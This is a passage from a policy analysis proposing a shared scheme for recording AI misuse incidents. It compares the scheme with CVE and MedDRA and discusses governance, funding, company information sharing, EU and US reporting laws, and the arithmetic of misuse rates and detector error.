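The rule field also makes trends easier to interpret. Suppose companies record 500 incidents one year, 120 of which broke only an AI company's terms. The next year one company tightens its terms, and the figures rise to 560 and 180. The recorded total has risen by 12%, but the number of other incidents is still 380. Without the rule field, analysts could mistake the effect of the new terms for a rise in abuse.

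Some contested cases break no rule. If an AI company changed its terms to permit police surveillance, police could use its system to monitor protesters without breaking the terms or local law. A human rights organisation might still argue that the monitoring harmed the protesters, and harm alone is enough to meet the definition of misuse. The record could then list the rule broken as "none identified" and include a DISPUTED tag with both sides' explanations, so parallel judgements would still be useful in a small number of cases.

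Recording breaches of the law creates another difficulty. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a dissident who drafts leaflets with a chatbot has broken the law, and officials could submit the case as misuse. Readers could filter out offences against that law, but the dissident would still be in a misuse database. The scheme should therefore require more than a breach of local law before accepting a record, such as a breach of the AI company's terms or evidence of harm to an identifiable person. The governing body would probably have to vote on this requirement, but voting on one general rule that anyone could read and criticise seems better than voting on every contested case.

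### Whether neutral wording is possible

Critics could object that it is impossible to describe an act without judging it. "Track or profile people" sounds milder than "surveillance", so a government might welcome the wording and the people it targets might resent it. "Attack or copy an AI system" groups distillation with deliberate attacks, although a company that uses distillation may regard it as ordinary competition. Even a neutrally worded category would be part of a database of misuse, and someone had to decide which acts should have a category.

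GIFCT's history supports the objection. The UN list, which looked like an impartial standard, left out most far-right violence. In a follow-up to its article on the list, GNET (2021) published a proposal for a definition of violent extremism that would be "value neutral and global". Anyone writing such a definition would still have to choose which kinds of violence, and of support for violence, to include.

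No wording is completely neutral, but some depends less on the coder's values. To code a police case as "track or profile people", coders need only establish what the police did, whereas "illegitimate surveillance" also requires them to decide whether the police were justified. A detailed code for distillation would distinguish it from deliberate attacks, and another could record whether a political campaign hid its source.

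The managers can test a wording by asking police advisers and privacy campaigners to code the same 100 surveillance cases independently, then measuring their agreement. If both groups chose "track or profile people" for largely the same cases, the wording would be neutral enough for counting. If coders disagreed much more between the groups than within them, the category would still depend on people's values, and the managers should rewrite it or publish the two groups' counts separately.

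## Who runs the scheme and who pays for it

Someone has to test the scheme, hear objections, publish new versions and pay the coders. CVE and MedDRA divide this work in nearly opposite ways. Hundreds of organisations write CVE's records, and one government funds the office that coordinates the system. One main office maintains MedDRA, and the drug companies that use it pay for that office.

### How CVE shares out the work

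About 500 CNAs assign CVE identifiers and write the records. Many are software makers that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, national security teams, research groups and companies that run bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

Under the CVE Program's rules, each CNA must publish its scope, which states which flaws it handles. A software maker's scope might cover all its products or only two of them. The Root that supervises the CNA approves the scope, and the program's Secretariat has the final say. If a flaw falls within several scopes, the CNA with the most appropriate one, usually the maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. A maker can lose this privilege if it takes requests only from people who accept terms that would interfere with publishing a record. People requesting an identifier may then go to another CNA.

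Flaws that no other CNA covers go to a CNA of last resort. It follows the same rules as other CNAs but may skip some steps, such as notifying software makers outside the program, because it can receive many requests.

The CVE Board approves changes to the rules. Any participant can propose a change, and the Board must document how it decides. The Board can also grant exceptions and remove a CNA for serious or repeated breaches. Roots may add rules for the CNAs under them if these don't conflict with the main rules, so a Root for one country or industry can adapt the system.

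MITRE is the Secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort, so the system is less decentralised than it looks. In these roles, MITRE approves scopes, hears appeals and assigns identifiers. This keeps expertise in one place, but an organisation that disagreed with MITRE over one of these jobs would still have to deal with it on the others.

In a misuse scheme, company A's scope could cover its chatbot, and company B's scope could cover its image generator. The invented fraud falls within both scopes, so the company that opened a record first could keep it. The translation falls within neither, so an authority of last resort would have to record it if the police found the open-weight model on a seized laptop.

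### One sponsor and one contract

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board by letter that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. The CNAs had their own staff and budgets but needed MITRE's central services to reserve identifiers and publish records.

Several Board members responded by announcing a CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to end the program's dependence on one government. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. Later that year it became a CVE Root, which allows it to recruit and supervise CNAs. This spreads supervision more widely but doesn't fund the central services.

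A year after the scare, CISA was still the CVE Program's only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch responsible for the program, said in April 2026 that funding was secure and had "never been an issue", but gave no details. CISA had also said in 2025 that the problem was contract administration, not a lack of money. That may be true, but a contract delay could have stopped the same services for users as a lack of money. Cerkovnik also said that a government shutdown was complicating her agency's decisions.

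If the central office of a misuse scheme closed, companies A and B would still have case M-0417 in their files. But a bank that confirmed a loss the following week would have nobody to report it to, so the case would remain marked "harm unknown".

### More records than people to check them

CVE's workload is also growing quickly. Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, forecast in April that the program would publish 70,135 records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, had forecast about 50,000 for the year.

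More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July about flaws found with AI. Participants described backlogs, burnout and, in some cases, ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms, and these were often written well enough that dismissing them took real work. A minority of participants had noticed no meaningful change, and people with complaints may have been the most likely to attend. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security examined publication figures for individual CNAs and found signs of recent growth, but he warned against relying on anecdotes.

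This load falls unevenly across the 500 CNAs. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. CNAs of last resort may then have to decide with incomplete information. The forum reached no clear consensus on how much the program should change. A misuse scheme's authority of last resort would likewise get the hardest cases, such as those involving open-weight models or companies that have closed, so it would need a larger budget per case than other authorities.

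In 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database had to cut back on enriching CVE records with severity scores, CWE codes and lists of affected products. This left users more dependent on whatever the CNA supplied. CNAs kept issuing new identifiers because hundreds of organisations share the cost of assigning them, whereas much of the enrichment had depended on one office.

A misuse scheme that ran short of money would probably cut incident coding first, which could distort its statistics. Suppose the central office codes all 500 incidents one year and finds 200 frauds. The next year it can afford to code only 300 of another 500, so it picks the most serious ones and finds 90 frauds. The count falls by more than half, even if there were 200 frauds again. If the office had coded a random 300 instead, it would have found about 120 frauds, and multiplying by 500/300 would have given an estimate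 of about 200. It could still read the most serious cases separately.

### The trial for frontier AI companies

AI companies are also becoming a source of CVE records. Cerkovnik said in April that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the program. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a trial role for those whose AI finds flaws faster than the usual process can absorb them. The companies must follow the ordinary CNA rules and several extra conditions:

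- A person must validate the findings, and the company must provide evidence that others can reproduce.
- The company may not assign an identifier if the software's maker is itself a CNA or appears by name under another CNA on the program's list.
- If the maker's security policy names a different CNA, the company must try to work with that CNA first.
- Any other maker can choose a CNA for itself. The company may assign the identifier only if no CNA has done so after 72 hours.
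- The company must check for duplicates, warn makers before making a flaw public and, where feasible, propose a fix.
- It should not assign an identifier if the flaw could matter only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

The trial runs for six months. The program will then review the results, risks and workload, and may extend, change or end the arrangement.

A misuse scheme could copy the fixed trial period, the review and the human check. But the pilot's conditions mostly guard against companies reporting too much, and with misuse the danger is that they report too little. An AI company gains a reputation for skill when it finds a flaw in someone else's software, but if company A records the dating fraud, it tells the public that criminals used its chatbot. The scheme would therefore need some safeguard against underreporting. For example, an outside reviewer could read a random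 sample of the accounts that company A banned but did not record as misuse.

### MedDRA's single office

ICH, the council that owns MedDRA, had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Its MedDRA Steering Committee sets the direction. A contractor, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), reviews requests, writes and distributes the releases, and trains users. A separate organisation supports users in Japan.

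IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, used to hold the rights as trustee for ICH, according to an older entry by the National Library of Medicine. ICH was an informal body until October 2015, when it became a non-profit association under Swiss law. The managers of a misuse scheme should set up a legal entity at the start to hold the rights, which may otherwise end up with the company that has the most legal resources.

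Northrop Grumman held the contract to maintain MedDRA from 1999. Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH seeks bids to replace Northrop Grumman as MedDRA contractor* (2014) reports that ICH invited new bids after 15 years. An ICH spokeswoman called this good business practice and said it was no reflection on the contractor's performance. Fifteen years with one contractor gives rivals little chance to offer a better price, but the incumbent's staff know why they placed thousands of terms where they did, and a new contractor would have to learn this from the files.

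The work needs specialists. According to O'Hare and colleagues, an international panel helps the MSSO's medical officers review requests. The MSSO also ran two webinars to explain the COVID-19 terms when they came out, reaching more than 1,100 people. A misuse scheme would need people who understand fraud, hacking, propaganda and weapons, and few people know more than one of these well.

### Who pays for MedDRA, and who objects

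Companies pay for MedDRA according to their annual revenue, while regulators, academics and healthcare providers use it free. Fees have fallen as more organisations have joined. *ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines* (Mezher, 2017) reported reductions for 2017 and 2018, at a time when more than 5,000 subscribers shared the cost. ICH then cut every fee by another 5% from 2019 (Mezher, 2018, *ICH Updates on Guidelines, Future Topics*). By 2025, more than 9,000 organisations in 141 countries used MedDRA (GMP Publishing, 2025).

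Industry funding can bring influence, and ICH has tried to limit this in its wider work. Lenita Lindström-Gommers, a European Commission official who chaired ICH's Assembly, described the changes in slides titled *ICH Reform* (2016). They aimed, among other things, to separate regulators' decisions more clearly from the industry's and to make ICH less dependent on the previous form of industry funding. ICH normally decides by consensus. If that fails, only regulators can vote on whether to adopt a guideline.

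Drug companies still have a voice in running MedDRA. IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* lists a vice president of the drug company HUTCHMED among the federation's delegates to the Steering Committee. The delegate has set up and run a company's drug-safety system and should know which terms cause problems. The risk is that a company might prefer a mild-sounding term for a reaction to its own drug. Regulators use the same vocabulary, so they have good reason to resist such terms.

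Licensing has also caused problems for researchers. *Semantic Queries Expedite MedDRA Terms Selection Thanks to a Dedicated User Interface* describes a tool that helps drug-safety specialists find the right terms. The researchers could not release it to the public because users would need valid licences for both MedDRA and SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records. Free access for academics doesn't solve this, because they still can't share what they build with everyone else.

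Governments, rather than companies, can also pay for a scheme, as they do for SNOMED CT. SNOMED International's *2025 Membership Joining Fee* lists a price for each country, from $113 for Dominica to $321,967 for Brazil and $2,538,817 for China. This spares companies the cost, but if a country's government doesn't join, companies can't fill the resulting gap in coverage.

An AI misuse scheme would be better if anyone could read, copy and build on its categories, as people can with CVE and CWE. Small companies, journalists and police forces would be much less likely to use a scheme they had to license. A free scheme would earn nothing from its readers, so its funding would have to come from the companies that submit records, from governments or from charitable foundations.

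### What happens when nobody pays for upkeep

CSET's AI Harm Framework is the closest example from AI. Its coders classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then the work stopped. The definitions and codes remain, but researchers cannot use CSET's data to compare harms in 2023 with harms in 2026 until someone learns the codebook and applies it to more than two years of incidents.

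CSET's coding was partly an illustration, so stopping it was not necessarily a failure. It does show that publishing a good framework doesn't make anyone responsible for continuing to use it. The AI Incident Database could go on adding incidents without CSET's codes, but a scheme that companies and regulators relied on to track trends would need a plan for who takes over if its coders stop.

CSET coded 300 incidents in two years, or about 12 a month. A scheme with 500 incidents a year would need to code about 42 a month, more than three times as many.

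Classifying the cases would take a manageable amount of labour. If two people each spent two hours on a case and a third spent an hour settling their differences, five hundred cases a year would take 2,500 hours, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. Language models could reduce this. Most of the budget would probably go on work that automation doesn't reduce, such as writing rules, handling disputes, keeping evidence secure and persuading companies to answer questions.

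### Five possible hosts

An existing organisation could run a misuse scheme, or its backers could create a new one.

| Host | Independence | Access to confidential data | Speed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Weak, because members would judge their own records | Good, if members trust one another | Fast when members agree | Fees from a few large companies |
| Standards body | Fairly good, with several interests on each committee | Poor, since it writes documents and doesn't handle cases | Slow, often several years | Sales of standards, and experts' unpaid time |
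| OECD | Independent of companies but not of member governments | Limited to what companies and governments volunteer | Slow when governments must agree | Government contributions |
| Government institute | Independent of companies but not of its own government | Potentially good, through law or agreements | Fast | One public budget |
| Non-profit | Depends on its funders and board | Only by agreement | Fast | Grants, contracts or fees |

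An industry body would be the easiest to start, and GIFCT shows that competing companies can exchange sensitive material through one. But GIFCT's members mostly share fingerprints of what other people posted, while members of a misuse scheme would also be setting rules that affect how bad their own products look. If a proposed rule would double the number of frauds that company A has to record, company A should be able to argue that the rule is unworkable, but it shouldn't have a deciding vote.

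A standards body's procedures give outsiders reasons to trust the result, but they are far too slow for a list of scam types that changes every six months. Once companies have used the few core answers for some years without needing to change them, a standards body could adopt those and leave the optional detail to someone else.

The OECD could build on its existing reporting framework and AI incident monitor, and governments listen to it. But China is not a member, and the studio behind the dating apps in Anthropic's report was based there. The OECD's monitor works from news articles, and running a confidential store of company records would be a very different job.

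Government institutes may have the best chance of seeing what companies keep private. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when the model was otherwise available only to the 40 members of a restricted programme. This is encouraging, but checking company A's files on the dating fraud would require reading customers' private messages, which testing a model does not. Companies may also hesitate to send evidence to a government that could later use it against them. And a government institute would be in an awkward position if a record described surveillance by its own country's police.

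A non-profit avoids some of these conflicts, but it isn't necessarily independent. MITRE, which runs CVE, is a non-profit, and the program came within a day of losing its contract because one agency paid for it. A non-profit that took most of its income from one AI company would be just as exposed, and readers could reasonably question its figures for that company.

### A possible arrangement

No existing host does well on all four points, so dividing the jobs makes sense. Companies could assign identifiers and first codes themselves, within published scopes, as CNAs do. They already have the evidence, and a central office that tried to open every record would soon have a backlog. A small non-profit could maintain the categories, match records from different companies and recode a sample, because these jobs need one set of rules and access to all the records.

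Companies could keep the confidential evidence themselves. Reviewers from the non-profit could inspect company A's letters on its premises and take away only the codes and a short factual summary. This would be slower than keeping everything in one archive, but a thief who broke into the non-profit would not find the letters. Government institutes could check the non-profit's work in the same way, at least for the most serious categories.

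The board should include regulators, independent researchers, banks or consumer groups that represent victims, and AI companies. ICH's voting rule is a good model for settling the definitions. Companies would help draft them and could argue against them, but if the board couldn't agree, only the other members would vote. Company staff could have full votes on practical matters such as file formats and release dates, where they know the most and have less reason to skew the result.

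Basing fees on revenue, as MedDRA does, seems fair but would be riskier with few payers. Suppose the scheme costs $3 million a year and ten AI companies share the bill in proportion to revenue. If one of them earns 40% of the total, it pays $1.2 million. If that company left over a definition it disliked, the other nine would have to raise their combined payments from $1.8 million to $3 million, an increase of 67%. That risk could influence the board whenever it discussed the company's records.

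Capping each payer's share at 20% of the budget would weaken the threat. A payer at the cap would contribute $600,000, and losing it would raise everyone else's share by 25%. Governments and foundations would need to make up the difference, preferably through grants that end in different years. The non-profit should also build a reserve that covers a year without new income. On these figures that is $3 million, a lot to ask of funders before the scheme has produced any statistics, so the reserve would probably have to grow over several years. The non-profit should also deposit a copy of the records and software with a second organisation that has agreed to take over.

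## Why organisations adopt a scheme, or do not

Even a well-funded scheme is useless if companies don't send it records. Drug companies had to use MedDRA once regulators chose it, whereas CVE began as a voluntary list that people used because it saved them work.

### How regulators spread MedDRA

Before MedDRA, the FDA coded drug reactions with its own list, COSTART, and most European organisations used the World Health Organization's list, WHO-ART. The FDA switched to MedDRA in November 1997, when it opened a new database of reports. The first official release followed in March 1999, and many regulators now require MedDRA, according to O'Hare and colleagues.

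Drug companies already had a legal duty to report adverse reactions, so the regulators only had to change the vocabulary of those reports. Companies that sold the same drug in all three markets also stood to gain, because they could code a reaction once for all the regulators.

MedDRA's designers took many of its terms from COSTART, WHO-ART and other existing lists, so a company could often convert an old record by looking up its term. This made old records less of an obstacle to adoption. Terms that MedDRA had split were harder to convert, as were split terms in MITRE's ATT&CK.

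A misuse scheme could start the same way, by including every heading AI companies already use. OpenAI's "Covert IO" and Anthropic's "influence operations" would both map to the core answer "run a covert influence campaign", and the two companies could load their old cases without rereading them all.

MedDRA's maintainers have also made the terminology easier to use for people who don't know it. In January 2021 the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre launched a digital form for reporting reactions to vaccines. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the maintainers helped link the form's short list of common reactions to the matching MedDRA terms. People could choose from that list, search the full dictionary or type their own words. A bank employee reporting a romance scam would need an equally simple form.

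### How CVE spread without a mandate

Customers, like Mann and Christey before them, wanted to match results from different security tools, so a scanner that reported CVE identifiers was more useful than one that didn't. Each product that adopted the identifiers made them more useful to the next product to adopt them.

Public bodies began supporting the list later, starting in 2002, three years after it opened, when the US standards agency NIST recommended that federal agencies use CVE names. In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, which it lists by CVE number. By then most of the industry had been using the numbers for years. The program had about 327,000 records by April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

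AI companies would have a weaker reason to start using shared identifiers. A CVE identifier refers to a publicly described flaw, so a scanner maker benefits from using it even if its rivals keep everything else secret. Company A gains much less from giving the dating fraud a shared identifier if company B never opens a matching record.

Suppose there are ten AI companies, and each fraud uses two of them, with every pair equally likely. If three companies join the scheme, only 3 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two members, so the scheme can match at most 7% of the frauds. With five members the figure is 22%, and with eight it is 62%. Early members would do nearly all the work of joining and see very little of the benefit. Real criminals probably favour the largest services, so the scheme could match more frauds if the two or three biggest companies joined first.

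### Schemes that faded

COSTART faded because the FDA stopped using it. Its categories may have been good, but companies had used them mainly because their regulator did.

CSET stopped applying its taxonomy to the AI Incident Database in 2024. Paeth and colleagues found that GMF, the other prominent taxonomy, covered only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database at the time. The most likely reason for the low coverage is that coding took skilled labour and no company or regulator needed the result to do its job. Researchers found the codes useful, but they could usually manage with a sample.

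Rewards seem to matter for reporting too. Bieringer and colleagues compared collections of AI incidents and flaws as of June 2024. Huntr, which pays people for finding flaws in AI software, had more than 1,000 entries. Two other collections that accepted submissions, LVEs and AIRD, had 36 and 4. The comparison is rough, because the three accept different things and some had been open longer than others, but it suggests that a scheme that offers contributors nothing will probably receive few submissions.

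### What an AI company gains and risks

The main benefit is earlier warning about people who move between services. If company B bans its 20 accounts and passes on the payment details behind them, company A might find its own 40 accounts weeks sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that sharing has led to concrete safety and security improvements at its member companies. The Forum is a non-profit founded by AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it gives no figures.

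In any single case, the company that spots the fraud first does the work and the others benefit, so it gains from sharing only if they return the favour later. Cooperation is easier when every company is a potential victim. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked efforts to copy their models by distillation, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). These companies compete fiercely, but distillation costs all of them money. In the dating fraud, the losses fall on people who may never have used either company's product. A scheme that relied only on companies' own interests would probably collect good data on distillation and poor data on romance scams.

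Companies also have reasons not to share incidents. Record M-0417 would show the date on which company A learned about the fraud, and a victim's lawyer might ask why some accounts were still open a week later. The Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

US law offers some protection, but it is limited and may lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them, and shields certain kinds of monitoring and sharing from liability. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Even an extension might not help company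 A much, because a batch of affectionate letters is hard to describe as a cyber threat. A new US council for operators of essential services lacks the liability protections of the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

Concern for reputation may discourage companies from joining a shared scheme, even though they already publicise misuse of their products. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least six reports of misuse that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. In its own reports, a company chooses which cases to include and how to describe them. A shared scheme would show its total next to its rivals' totals, and the company with the best investigators might well have the highest total because it would find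 more cases.

Sharing incident data creates privacy risks for users as well as companies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even after their names have been removed from a file. A person whom company A bans by mistake might also lose access to company B's service. Companies could reduce both risks by sharing as few personal details as possible and passing on corrections as quickly as accusations.

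Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. If companies A and B jointly decided which customers to refuse, a competition authority might ask whether fraud was the only reason. Exchanging facts about the fraud and deciding separately whom to ban is safer. The Forum has already had to design its sharing arrangements to comply with antitrust law, so people building a misuse scheme could learn from its lawyers.

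### Where companies share information now

The Forum runs the most developed channel. Its six participating companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. They can share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to models, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to them or manipulate them
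- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum wants to bring in other AI companies and to make its arrangements compatible with incident reporting.

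The invented fraud doesn't fit this agreement well. The fraudsters didn't jailbreak the chatbot or break into company A's systems, and writing love letters is not a capability that threatens society. The three headings also describe kinds of information, so members couldn't use them to count frauds or influence campaigns even if they put every case under one of them.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with information, which would be useful in a misuse scheme too. For instance, recipients may profile threat actors only for safety and security. Under a similar rule, company B could use A's record to look for the fraudsters but not to tell A's customers that B's product was safer.

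The US government has several other channels at various stages:

- CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI systems.
- The White House called for an AI information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, in July 2025. In February 2026 a CISA official described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).
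- In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).
- A presidential AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It adopted nothing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

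Some people doubt that new bodies are the right solution. IT-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres. CISA has long worked with infrastructure operators, but it has been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could struggle without CISA.

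In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes NVIDIA, announced plans for another exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Like the government's channels, the exchange is mainly about security, so a romance scam that involves no hacking would not fit it well.

These channels have not given the industry common categories for misuse. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that AI still had no standard classification of incidents. In September, Anthropic was still using its own seven harm areas and labels for the groups behind the misuse. A company that receives a warning from Anthropic has to translate it into its own categories before adding it to a count.

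### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover serious AI incidents in the EU, California and New York.

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
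| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after a model is stolen, altered or out of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
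| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

An amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, or as safety parts of regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product laws.

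The effect on incident reports is less clear. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act. The duty to report serious incidents is in a later chapter, in Article 73, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and Chapter III includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

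Article 73 will cover small companies too once it applies. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets them meet some quality-management rules more simply but does not exempt them from this article. Companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report to the EU's AI Office, so a large AI company would deal mostly with one authority.

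The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for makers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that they meet a separate duty in the AI Act. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the amendment's delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect it.

California's threshold is very high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

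### The invented fraud under these laws

Suppose the dating fraud costs one victim her savings of €80,000, and her bank tells company A.

Company A would have nothing to report under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally high-risk. Under the code of practice, someone could argue that losing €80,000 is serious harm to property and that the chatbot indirectly led to it. Company A's lawyers would probably disagree, and it isn't obvious who would be right. Company A clearly wouldn't have to report the incident in California or New York.

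If the victim then killed herself, the code might require a report within ten days, because the EU's definition includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to. California and New York would still not require one, because they count a single death only if it follows from the theft, alteration or loss of control of a model.

A much larger fraud could also stay below the American threshold of $1 billion in damage. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's report talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. To reach the threshold, it would have had to take an average of $40,000 from each of them.

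The definitions leave out most of the statuses a misuse record could have. The EU's rules require actual harm, so they exclude attempts that were refused or interrupted and those whose results are unknown. California's rules cover one kind of event before any harm occurs, but that event involves a model deceiving its developer, which is not misuse. Companies will mostly record harm as "unknown", so the great majority of recorded misuse would probably fall below every threshold.

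The EU's form for serious incidents would be a poor fit for the remaining cases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and focuses on harm to the system's users. In the hypothetical fraud case, nothing went wrong with the system, and its users were the criminals.

### A mandate first, or usefulness first

The strongest reason to begin with a mandate is that it removes the problem of early membership. All ten companies would join at once, including those that would rather not, and the scheme could match frauds from its first day. Some researchers go further and want companies to report every incident and near miss. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, harms that look minor individually can be severe in total, and romance scams are a good example.

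The Forum opposes broad duties, arguing that they would overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings, since anything they told one another might create a legal obligation. The Forum's members aren't neutral, because they would have to comply with these duties, but the second objection is serious. If mentioning the dating fraud to company B triggered a 15-day deadline, company A would ask its lawyers before calling, and the fraudsters would gain several days.

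A mandate also fixes categories in law, though nobody has yet tested a shared set on real misuse cases. Coders have struggled to agree even on whether an incident was malicious. It would be a mistake to make companies liable for coding errors before anyone knows how often careful coders disagree.

MedDRA's history offers only limited encouragement for a mandate. Regulators could impose a vocabulary because they already received large numbers of reports, including reports of mild reactions, and AI regulators have no such supply. If they required MedDRA-style codes now, the codes would cover only the few serious incidents that companies must report by law, which would still leave out the dating fraud.

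It therefore seems better to start by making the scheme useful. A few large companies could exchange identifiers and the three core answers for cases they already discuss, and they would find out within months whether the records helped them catch people. But the companies would leave out whatever embarrassed them, and nobody could make them include it.

Governments could help from the beginning without requiring anyone to join. They could protect companies that share misuse records in good faith, as US law does for sharing information on cyber threats, and extend that protection to records of fraud. They could also use the same core questions in their own reporting forms, so that a company would not have to code an incident once to share it with rivals and again for each authority. The European Commission could include these questions in its guidance on monitoring AI systems after their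 release, which it must publish with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The EU's AI Board, which represents the member states, can also recommend improvements to serious-incident reporting.

If large companies still refused to take part after two or three years, a regulator could require them to publish yearly totals by category and let outside reviewers check a sample. Company A would then have to include the dating fraud in its figures, but it wouldn't need to file a legal notice about it or worry that warning company B would trigger one.

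## Measuring misuse across organisations

If every AI company published yearly totals under the same categories, readers would at least know that two figures for fraud covered the same kind of misuse. But two companies with identical problems can still publish very different totals, because a total also depends on how many people use the service, how well the company looks for misuse and which cases it decides to record.

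### Choosing a denominator

To get a rate, analysts divide a count by an amount of use, called the denominator. Suppose company A records 200 frauds in a year and has 100 million users, while company B records 50 frauds and has 10 million users. A has 2 frauds per million users and B has 5.

If A's users make 10 requests each that year and B's make 50, A handles 1 billion requests and B handles 500 million. That gives A 0.2 frauds per million requests and B 0.1. A therefore has the higher fraud rate per request, although B has the higher rate per user.

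A regulator who wants to know what share of customers are criminals needs a rate per user, while a company deciding how much traffic to check needs a rate per request. Both rates can be misleading. Fraudsters who open many accounts inflate the number of users. An AI agent may make hundreds of requests to finish one task, so as customers switch from chatbots to agents, misuse per request will fall even if criminals are just as active.

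Business customers also complicate the count, because an AI company might count a studio like the one behind the dating apps as one customer, however many people it reaches. Companies should therefore publish the number of both accounts and requests, and separate use of their own apps from use through other firms' software. If they consider exact figures a trade secret, they could round them to the nearest 10%, which would affect the rates far less than the errors described below.

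Nobody has a good denominator for open-weight models. A developer can count downloads but not what people do with the copies.

### How detector errors distort a rate

AI companies handle far too many requests for people to read, so they use software to flag suspicious ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of misuse that it flags. Its specificity is the share of innocent use that it leaves alone. The share of all use that the detector flags is:

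flagged share = sensitivity × misuse rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − misuse rate)

Suppose 0.1% of requests at companies A and B are misuse, and both companies' detectors have a sensitivity of 90%. A's detector has a specificity of 99%, and B's has a specificity of 99.9%. A flags 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1.09% of requests. B flags 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.19%.

| Out of 1 million requests | Company A | Company B |
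|---|---|---|
| Real misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misuse that the detector flags | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent requests that the detector flags | 9,990 | 999 |
| All flags | 10,890 | 1,899 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.3% | 47.4% |

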